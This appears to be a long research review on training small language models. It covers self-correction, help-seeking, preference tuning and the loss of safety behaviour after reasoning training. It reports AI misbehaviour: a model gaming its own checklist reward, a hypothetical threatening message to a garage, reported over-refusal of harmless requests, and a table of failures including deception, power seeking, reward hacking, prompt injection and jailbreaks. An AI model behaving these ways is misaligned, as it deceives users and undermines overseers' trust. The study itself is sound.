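Training on documents alone nearly halved the IFEval score, to 45 percent. Mixing in chat replies written by Qwen3-8B prevented most of the loss, but no mixture prevented all of it. To repair a model that had lost six points, the company used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. The model regained four points, and the remaining gap of two is small enough to be chance. Its score on the documents also rose, although this stage contained none of them, so the model had probably learned facts that it was failing to express. The company didn't report repairing the model trained on documents alone, so it is unknown whether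 the method can reverse such severe damage.

Distillation pulls the student towards the teacher in everything, including skills where the student had become better. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), distillation from an earlier version recovered 81 percent of the losses on six damaged benchmarks but lowered the IFEval score by 2.6 points. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on instruction following with two different teachers, and found that moving closer to the teacher did not guarantee that the student followed instructions better. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) had more encouraging results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned safety rules from the 7-billion version and kept its accuracy on medical questions, where it scored about 4 points higher than a student trained on the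 teacher's own text.

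## Can small models be trained to check themselves and seek help?

Training can make small models better at checking and revising their answers, but much of the benefit comes from better first answers rather than successful corrections. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. When a small model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, learning to ask a stronger model for the missing facts helps more than learning to check itself, as long as it can connect to the stronger model.

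### The 2024 dispute over verifiers

Two papers from early 2024 seem to disagree about whether small models can learn to correct themselves. *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reported that models with 6 to 13 billion parameters could. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters could learn to revise, but needed a much stronger model to identify which answers to revise.

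Han and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 15,000 examples from two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Each example contains an answer, a verdict and, if the answer is wrong, a correction. They took the corrections from the answer key and had GPT-3.5 write explanations. They left the wrong answers out of the training loss, so the models did not learn to produce them.

Accuracy rose by 0 to 5.6 percentage points between the first answer and the final one. ChatGLM-6B gained the most: of its 500 answers on the science test, it changed 59 from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. Llama 2 7B gained nothing on that test because it judged 99.6 percent of its answers right, when only 52.2 percent were. Some of the corrections may also have been luck. CuteGPT-7B switched to another option on 117 questions it had got wrong, and 39 of the new answers were right, which is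 the number expected from picking at random among the other three options.

Zhang and colleagues separated the decision to revise from the revision itself. To train the model to revise, they showed it one of its wrong solutions beside a right one and had it explain the errors. They kept the explanations that led it to a correct answer, then fine-tuned the model to write such explanations and corrections without seeing the right solution. They then used three verifiers to decide which answers the model should revise: GPT-4, a classifier built from the same small model, and a perfect verifier that used the answer key.

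On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, Gemma 7B's score rose from 36.3 percent to 36.7 percent with its own verifier, 42.5 percent with GPT-4 as the verifier and 47.4 percent with a perfect verifier. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 37.2 percent to 37.5 percent with its own verifier and 41.4 percent with GPT-4.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Han and colleagues measured only the combined effect of judging and revising, and the models that approved nearly all their answers gained almost nothing. The same thing happened to Gemma 7B on common-sense questions, where its verifier triggered a revision in 0.6 percent of cases although 32.8 percent of the answers were wrong. Small models can learn to revise, but they often fail to detect which answers need it. The GPT-4 result is useful mainly for locating the problem, since an app with access to GPT-4 could get the answer from it directly.

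The small verifier was more useful for comparing several solutions. Using its scores to weight a vote among ten solutions raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 37.2 to 44.3 percent, and revising the low-scoring solutions before the vote raised it to 46.0 percent. This fits the later results on terminal tasks, where small models gained from ranking their own attempts.

### Learning from successful revisions

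*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) describes STaSC, a method that trains a model on its own successful corrections. The experiments used 500 factual questions for training and another 500 for testing. The model answers a question and then tries to correct its answer. A program scores each version 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model then trains on the corrections that raised the score from 0 to 1, and the cycle repeats.

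Every training example changes the answer, which discourages the model from approving everything but doesn't teach it to keep a right answer. The researchers tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. For Phi-3 Mini, this lowered the best corrected score from 39.4 to 35.6 percent, though the scores varied widely with the added examples.

Before training, Phi-3 Mini answered 29.4 percent of questions correctly on its first try. In the most successful version, its accuracy was 39.2 percent on the first try and 39.4 percent after correction. The model had therefore mainly learned to answer correctly on the first try, although it was trained only on corrections. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved less. In the main comparison, its first-try accuracy rose from 21.2 percent to at most 24.4 percent, and its accuracy after correction peaked at 23.2 percent.

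These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the training round that scored best on the test questions. The scoring rule also has a loophole, since a model could earn a 1 by naming several candidates.

### Rewarding checks and corrections

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to alternate between solving a problem and checking the answer until a check accepts it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they began with 3,111 examples of one to four attempts each. The failed attempts came from the model itself, and harder problems had more of them. A check follows each attempt, rejecting every answer but the last. The checks test an answer without solving the problem again, for instance by substituting it into the equation. As in Han and colleagues' method, the model was not trained to reproduce the wrong attempts.

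Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems followed. The researchers compared two rewards:

outcome reward = +1 if the last answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

process reward = +1 for each right answer and each right verdict, −1 for each wrong one

Suppose the model gives $1160 for the garage quote, rejects it, gives $1260 and accepts that. The outcome reward is +1 for the whole reply. The process reward is −1 for the first total and +1 for each of the other three steps. Both rewards discourage a model from accepting a wrong answer or replacing a right one with a wrong one. If the model rejects a right answer but then finds it again, only the process reward directly penalises the rejection.

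The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems each model solved. For comparison, it includes results for the same models fine-tuned on a similar number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Before training | Long solutions | S2R examples | Then process reward | Then outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
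| Qwen2-7B | 51.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's often-quoted rise from 51.0 to 81.6 percent came from training on the 3,111 examples, before any reinforcement learning. Little of the gain seems specific to checking, because training on the long solutions worked almost as well. The model also had not been instruction-tuned, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2 percent. The gains were smaller for the other two models, which had already been instruction-tuned.

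Reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's revisions safer. With the outcome reward, the share of correct first answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 1.96 to 0.97 percent, and the share of wrong first answers that it corrected rose from 6.5 to 13.6 percent. If those rates apply to MATH-500, its first answers were right about 83 percent of the time and revision added about 1.5 points. Before reinforcement learning, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 0.4 points. Most of the improvement was still in the first attempt, even though the model had been trained to correct itself.

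### Training only the verdict

A model can also improve at solving problems when training rewards it only for judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems and used a program to mark the answers. Each model then judged a selection of its own answers and earned a reward only when its verdict matched the program's.

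If most answers in a batch were right, the model could earn most of the reward by approving everything. The researchers therefore put equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch, so that giving the same verdict every time would be correct only half the time. The training did not include revision, so it did not directly guard against the model changing right answers.

The table compares this with ordinary training on answers and with a version that alternates between the two. It gives the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests and the average number of tokens per reply.

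| Model | Answers only: accuracy / tokens | Verdicts only: accuracy / tokens | Alternating: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 / 1,604 | 21.7 / 1,227 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 / 3,273 | 29.5 / 1,936 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 / 4,458 | 38.4 / 1,152 | 40.3 |

Training on verdicts gave about the same accuracy as training on answers, with 24 percent fewer tokens in the smallest model and 74 percent fewer in the largest. On a phone, using fewer tokens may matter more than a point of accuracy. Chen and colleagues think the models learned to check only when something looked wrong. They tested this by planting mistakes in partial solutions, and the verdict-trained model recovered more often than the others, which supports their explanation. But training on answers may also have made replies longer, which would exaggerate the difference in tokens.

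Ordinary training on answers is also a weak baseline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With majority voting on MATH-500, it raised the score only from 52.2 to 54.2 percent, while training on verdicts raised it to 55.2 percent.

The researchers then combined the vote with the model's own verdicts on each solution. This helped the verdict-trained model slightly, raising its score from 55.2 to 56.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 25.8 to 27.2 percent on OlympiadBench. It made no difference on Minerva, another mathematics test. The AIME 2025 score rose from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, but that is only one more problem out of 30. Without the training, the same step did not help, and it lowered the model's Minerva score by 3.6 points.

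The model also improved at judging a different model's solutions, from 45.6 to 62.3 percent correct verdicts. This is still weak, because a judge that approved every solution might do as well. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which solves most MATH-500 problems.

### Beyond mathematics

Ma and colleagues tested whether the mathematics training carried over to other subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 61.1 to 90.8 percent on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and from 37.9 to 61.6 percent on FOLIO, which tests logical reasoning. It gained 10 points on predicting what code does and 4 on science questions. Again, much of the improvement may come from teaching a raw model to answer properly, since Qwen's instruction-tuned version also scores 61.6 percent on FOLIO.

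The model's checking carried over less well. On FOLIO, its checks caught 32 percent of its wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 29 percent afterwards. In the end, it corrected 7.3 percent of its wrong first answers and changed 4.1 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. Given how many first answers were right, these changes nearly cancelled out. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model may need training in a subject to recognise errors in it.

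Self-checking can also fail badly when a model's verdicts help set its own reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a case in which one model, being trained to follow instructions, wrote replies and judged them against a checklist. Without safeguards, the model gradually began answering "yes" to almost every item. Poor replies then earned high rewards, and the IFEval score fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

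Programming tasks allow a firmer safeguard because tests can show which solutions work. In *V_1* (2026), a model writes several programs and then scores them in pairs. The training uses a pair only if at least one program is correct, which stops the model from earning easy rewards by writing two bad programs and rejecting both. Training the model to write and score programs together also made its single attempts more accurate than training it only to write them.

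### Learning when to ask

None of these methods supplies a fact the model lacks. Lee and colleagues, who distinguished knowledge bottlenecks from execution bottlenecks, developed a method called FlyBy for that case. It trains a small model to reason first and to ask a stronger model a short question when it finds that something is missing. The small model chooses among three levels of help, from a reply of up to 128 tokens by DeepSeek-V4-Flash to one of up to 1,536 tokens by the more expensive DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The stronger model receives only the question, and the software rejects questions that copy too much of the original problem.

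In one physics problem, the model calculated a suspiciously small torque on an antenna. It asked how to calculate the drag on a cylinder, and the reply gave the relevant area as the diameter times the length. The model had used the area of the circular cross-section, so it redid the calculation and got the right answer. Two of eight continuations from the point before the question succeeded, compared with all eight from the point after the reply.

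To create training examples, Lee and colleagues took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B on 800 problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a question at points where the model's reasoning seemed uncertain. They kept a case only if all four continuations without help failed and at least three of four with help succeeded. The 95 cases that passed provided 285 examples of asking questions and using the replies. The researchers added 190 examples of ordinary reasoning so that the model would keep that ability.

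After this fine-tuning came 80 steps of reinforcement learning with the following reward:

reward = 1 − 0.1 × C if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

C measures the resources the small model uses on a problem, including both its own computation and its questions. It is scaled across the model's eight attempts, from 0 for the attempt that used the least to 1 for the one that used the most. Asking a question can therefore lower C if it replaces a long derivation. A right answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on C, and a wrong answer always earns 0, so using fewer resources raises the reward only when the answer is right. When the researchers doubled the penalty for C, training sometimes discouraged right answers because they used too many resources.

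The fine-tuning examples each contained a single question, but during reinforcement learning the model began to ask several, mostly of the cheapest helper.

### What the help is worth

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge, each of which Qwen3-4B had solved in at most four of 16 attempts. The table gives average scores in percent and the cost of eight attempts in thousandths of a dollar. "One early question" means that an untrained Qwen3-4B asked the cheapest helper one question before starting to reason.

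| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cost of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, one early question | 14.0 | 34.1 | 8.6 |
| FlyBy-4B | 16.9 | 46.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| FlyBy-8B | 22.2 | 51.8 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6 | 56.9 | 50.1 |

With eight attempts, FlyBy-4B scored 45.96 percent against 41.64 for Qwen3-14B, at 2.7 times lower cost. It also cost less than Qwen3-4B alone. But that lead is useful only if something picks out the right attempt, which small models do poorly. With one attempt, Qwen3-14B scored 5 points higher than FlyBy-4B, and FlyBy-8B matched Qwen3-14B at about 1.4 times lower cost.

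About half of FlyBy-4B's 25-point gain in pass@8 came from having a helper at all, since asking one early question raised the score by 13 points, and the rest came from training. Most of the helpers' replies did not reveal the answer. When Qwen3-4B received them with thinking off, its accuracy on a sample of these problems rose only from 10.2 to 12.2 percent. FlyBy-4B could also use other helpers, scoring 43 to 44 percent when models from OpenAI or Tencent replaced the DeepSeek ones.

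Sending the whole problem to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would often be simpler. One attempt solved 43.6 percent of the problems for $0.0063, slightly less than the cost of eight attempts by FlyBy-4B. FlyBy therefore makes most sense when the user doesn't want to share the full problem, though a short question can still reveal something private.

Other methods simplify the handover or control it more tightly. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the small model hands a problem to the large model when its confidence is low. This requires better confidence estimates than most small models give. *Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small model to write compact questions within a fixed budget.

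### Working offline

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that FlyBy would lose most of its advantage on these problems if it could not ask questions, though they did not test this. At points where FlyBy-4B chose to ask, the reply raised the chance of success by 5.3 points on average, while up to 512 more tokens of thinking added almost nothing. They also trained Qwen3-4B with a similar amount of reinforcement learning but no helper, and its pass@8 went from 21.2 to 21.6 percent.

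Documents stored on the device could replace some of the help. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia reached 25.8 percent with eight attempts and 7.2 percent with one. That is better than no help but well below FlyBy-4B, perhaps because a general encyclopedia seldom contains the specific fact needed in a usable form.

Lacking a connection may reduce performance less in mathematics, which depends less on facts the model lacks. In *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a small model can produce a special token that calls in a large model partway through a solution. With a low penalty for asking for help, the pair averaged 64.0 percent on five mathematics tests, 6.4 points more than the large model alone. With a high penalty, the small model asked for help only about 12 times per 1,000 problems, and the pair averaged 54.6 percent, about 3 points below the large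 model. The small model may already have been good at mathematics, so this second score may not be a result of the training.

Even with a connection, the helper may give a wrong reply and the small model may accept it. Offline, the ability to detect a missing fact could still be useful if the model told the user which fact was missing. Lee and colleagues trained FlyBy to request missing facts only from other models.

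## Does obeying instructions amount to serving human intent?

Obeying instructions is only part of serving a user's intent. Users leave a lot unsaid, including what they mean by an ambiguous phrase, what a good reply looks like and which methods would be unacceptable. Preference tuning teaches small models some of this, but training a model to reason can weaken what it learned. What it takes to restore this depends at least as much on the repair method as on the model's size.

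### Four layers of one request

Suppose the car owner types, "Write a text to the garage to get the price down. Use at most 40 words and no commas." A model could reply, "Cut the price today or I will post reviews saying you cheat your customers." The reply has 14 words and no commas, so a program that checks those rules would pass it. It still fails the owner, who needs the garage to repair the car and has no evidence of cheating.

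The request has four layers, and the reply satisfies only the first, the literal instruction. The second is the intended meaning. "The price" could be the $420 for labour, the $840 for parts or the total, and the owner might be happy with cheaper parts instead of a discount. The third is the owner's preferences about quality, such as a polite, specific message that is likely to work. The fourth is the limits that protect other people. A threat to publish false accusations would wrong the garage even if it worked and the owner was delighted.

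Rewarding a model for meeting verifiable constraints trains it only to obey instructions, which is different from serving the user's intent. As a result, one model learned to repeat required words instead of answering a question about the price of flowers.

### How people's preferences entered training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training GPT-3, a raw OpenAI model, to follow both explicit instructions and implicit intentions, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. Forty contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and score new replies. They then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to make highly scored replies more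 likely. The resulting model was called InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. Nearly all large models that people talk to now have similar tuning, so the first result does not mean that a small model can beat a large one today.

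In a comparison that bears more directly on obedience, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. These versions beat a common baseline in only 27 and 30 percent of comparisons, while InstructGPT beat it in 73 percent. One reason is that customers' requests differed from academic tasks. About 46 percent of these requests asked the model to generate text, and another 20 percent were brainstorming or chat. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, which are easier to check, made up 8 percent.

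InstructGPT learned mostly the preferences of its contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Contractors who had produced no training data liked its replies about as much as those who had, but Ouyang and colleagues did not claim it reflected human values in general. The tuning also lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text removed much of this loss.

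Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this drawback at different model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some conversations, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. After training on these choices, smaller models did worse on a wide range of tests, a decline the researchers called severe. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

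The study also found a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. A reward model trained on only one of these goals did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Larger reward models handled both goals better.

### Direct preference optimization

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the earlier comparison with GRPO used for verifiable constraints, learns straight from pairs of replies:

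loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊) ÷ π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) ÷ π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

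*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an example recipe that uses DPO against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. If the recipe were applied to the garage quote, the model would first give the correct total of $1260, and the user would reply, "Are you sure? I think it is $1160." The preferred reply keeps to $1260, and the rejected one accepts $1160.

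At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the firm reply twice as likely and the concession a quarter as likely, the expression in square brackets becomes log 2 + log 4, or 2.08. The recipe sets β to 0.1, so σ(0.208) is 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.59. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it would also fall if both replies became less likely but the concession's probability fell by a larger factor.

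In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025), DPO did little for a very small model. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for about eight hours and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its replies with an older model's on 805 prompts. Its win rate rose from 32.9 to 34.4 percent, a rise of less than one standard deviation. After adjusting for length, it fell from 16.4 to 15.0 percent, so the model may have gained mainly by writing more. Their best variant reached 36.0 percent, or 17.1 percent after the adjustment. These gains are also uncertain, because the researchers compared eight methods and the margins were small.

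A model trained on the judgements of another language model also learns that judge's preferences. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews evidence that language models used as judges favour longer replies, replies from their own model family and whichever option comes first. A small model trained on such judgements may learn to match the judge's preferences more than its user's. For example, it may give long answers to someone on a phone who might well prefer short ones.

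### Safety after reasoning training

Reasoning training rewards right answers and usually ignores the limits that protect others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the instruction-tuned models had an average safety score of 80 percent, while distilled reasoning models averaged 20 percent. The table shows other averages from the study, in percent, for models trained on worked solutions, with reinforcement learning or by distillation.

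| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of replies | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped replies | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary moral questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Questions about events after training refused | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

Lower is better on the first three measures. On the last, the model should refuse, because it cannot know the answer. Distilled models therefore refused many questions they could have answered and attempted most of those they could not. But they protected private details better than the instruction-tuned models. When the prompt contained examples of refusing to reveal such details, distilled models leaked them in 5 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for instruction-tuned models.

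The models trained on worked solutions leaked the details in 83 percent of cases but refused 83 percent of the moral questions. They also answered almost no questions about recent events correctly, even when those events happened before their training ended. This looks more like a failure to respond properly to many prompts than a change in values.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from drift, measured by how much more probable a reasoning model finds its own replies than the instruction-tuned model does:

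drift = average of log(P(y) ÷ Q(y)) over replies y from the reasoning model

P is the reasoning model's probability for a reply, and Q is the instruction-tuned model's. However, drift is a poor guide to toxicity. On neutral toxicity prompts, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted slightly further than one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but distillation raised average toxicity far less than reinforcement learning did.

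The drop in safety from 80 to 20 percent is also a flawed before-and-after comparison. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distilled DeepSeek models did not start from models with safety training. Much of the difference may therefore exist because they never had that training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmless mathematics training made a 7-billion-parameter model more willing to comply with harmful requests. This comparison avoids the problem if the model started from an instruction-tuned one. In one trace, the internal signal associated with seeing the request as harmful weakened as the model reasoned.

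Some safe behaviour remains available even in distilled models. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave harmful replies to 45 percent of requests on one benchmark. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut this to 23 percent, but accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 92 to 81 percent. Disabling the parts of the network most specific to reasoning also made the model safer, while disabling random parts did not. The researchers conclude that reasoning masks safe behaviour instead of erasing it. The test is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because they spared the parts that were most active on examples of safe replies.

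A different kind of extra computation had the opposite effect in Ouro, which complied with fewer harmful requests when it ran more loops.

### What restoring safety costs now

*Safety Tax* (2025) describes a loss in both directions: reasoning training makes a model less safe, and safety training afterwards makes it reason less well. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the second loss as a difference:

change in reasoning = score after safety training − score before it

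A negative result is the safety tax, which can be calculated from the figures in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) for seven small reasoning models and several training methods. One method trains the model to refuse harmful requests after a short, fixed thinking trace. In the paper's own method, also called ThinkSafe, the model is told that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, and it then writes its reasoning and refusal. A safety classifier removes unsafe replies, and the model trains on the rest without that instruction. It also trains on its own replies to harmless requests.

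Each cell gives three percentages: before safety training, after fixed refusals and after ThinkSafe. Reasoning is the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4 / 43.9 / 40.4 | 5.2 / 83.6 / 6.4 | 45.0 / 40.6 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7 / 38.5 / 28.7 | 1.2 / 61.6 / 2.0 | 64.9 / 64.0 / 64.4 |
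| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 / 33.1 / 9.6 | 0.8 / 32.0 / 2.8 | 74.5 / 74.3 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 24.4 / 9.1 | 0.4 / 37.6 / 1.2 | 76.1 / 78.0 / 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.3 / 66.1 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 8.4 / 1.2 | 53.8 / 52.9 / 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.0 / 52.3 / 40.2 | 1.2 / 43.6 / 0.4 | 69.2 / 67.6 / 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3 / 32.4 / 27.1 | 0.4 / 50.0 / 1.6 | 67.7 / 62.9 / 67.6 |

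With fixed refusals, the Qwen3 models repeat the pattern from 2022. The smallest loses 4.3 points in reasoning, and the largest, Qwen3-8B, gains 1.9. The distilled DeepSeek models show the reverse, losing 0.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.7 at 8 billion. The gain in Qwen3-8B is also doubtful, because it comes from science questions on which all six training methods raised the score by 7 to 11 points. The original model was probably losing points there for a reason unrelated to safety.

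ThinkSafe lowers reasoning scores by at most 1 point in any of the seven models. Much of the reasoning loss from safety training therefore comes from the training method. The source of the examples matters even when the teacher is about the same size as the student. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on safety examples written by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Size has a larger effect on how safe the models become. After ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B still gives harmful replies to 40 percent of the requests, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models do so for less than 10 percent. These results may somewhat overstate the models' safety, because Lee and colleagues used versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select the training examples and to grade the final replies.

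Alignment can still greatly weaken other skills in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested an adapter with adjustable strength. At a high setting, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5 points higher on TruthfulQA, but its score on school arithmetic fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7 points on TruthfulQA and lost only 2 in arithmetic. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem in models of this size. It looks for training pairs that cause less forgetting and includes IFEval among its tests.

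### Sycophancy and nine other failures

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models. For each failure, they chose a model that clearly had room to improve. The table lists the failures and the test that the agents never saw.

| Failure | What the model does | Model | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | Repeated pressure over false assumptions |
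| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | A different kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful steps for needless advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma 2 2B | New incentives to deceive |
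| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal details where it should not | Phi-4-mini | Cases under European data law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | Games that reward unethical choices |
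| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre processor and received its scores on three to five public benchmarks. They then shared the result and tried again. The rules forbade benchmark data and text from a stronger model, so most methods trained the model on a selection of its own replies.

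For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

One hallucination benchmark started at 0.577, so reaching 0.79 would close about half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of another gives a mean of 40 percent, and making no progress on one of them gives zero.

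The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, which took part in the research. For all ten failures, the method the agents ranked highest also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The improvements carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also had another AI model invent new situations to provoke each failure, in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better in almost all of these comparisons.

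Sycophancy was among the harder failures to fix. In two comparisons, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. A search that accepted only novel methods did at least as well on the sycophancy benchmarks but worse in the invented conversations, so a better benchmark score did not guarantee better behaviour. Holding firm is also useful only when the model is right. A small model that habitually held firm would reject the owner's correction to a wrong first total of $1160.

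The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts.

The main side effect was worse instruction following. IFEval scores dropped for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because each drop was within the margin of error, but with only 200 prompts, they could have missed a loss of up to 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, although several of the ten share a starting model and so the same original score. The methods that made small models follow the unstated parts of a request probably also made them somewhat worse at following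 explicit instructions.

The study also covered only failures that researchers had already described well enough to build benchmarks for. It did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because reasoning training can undo safe behaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to judge, AI agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Serving what a user really meant is often such a task.

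### When the request is unclear

A model that receives an ambiguous request can guess the meaning or ask. Asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Here q is the chance that the model's guess is right. If a wrong message to the garage would waste two minutes of the owner's time and a question would take 15 seconds to answer, the model should ask whenever q is below 87.5 percent. If the owner might send the wrong message without noticing, the model should ask much more readily.

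This rule needs a good estimate of q, and small models tend to be overconfident. Distilled models attempted a high proportion of questions about events after their training, which also suggests overconfidence, though recognising a missing fact is different from recognising an unclear request. Common training methods may also discourage models from asking questions. When a program rewards only a correct final answer to a single message, a reply that asks for more information gets no reward.

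Small models can learn to ask questions in some circumstances, as FlyBy-4B did. But FlyBy-4B asked a stronger model, which can supply a formula but has no information about whether the owner meant the parts or the labour. Training a model to ask users for clarification would need examples in which the user's answer changes what counts as a good reply. It would also need examples of clear requests that the model should carry out without asking, or the model might learn to ask every time.

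### Narrow jobs and free typing

For some jobs, a small model may need little of this training. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that most of an agent's calls to a language model are narrow and repetitive, and that the surrounding software needs one exact format every time. The paper calls producing that format reliably "behavioral alignment". If so, a small model fine-tuned on a single format would be a better choice than a large general one. A developer can also add or correct a behaviour overnight with a few hours of processor time.

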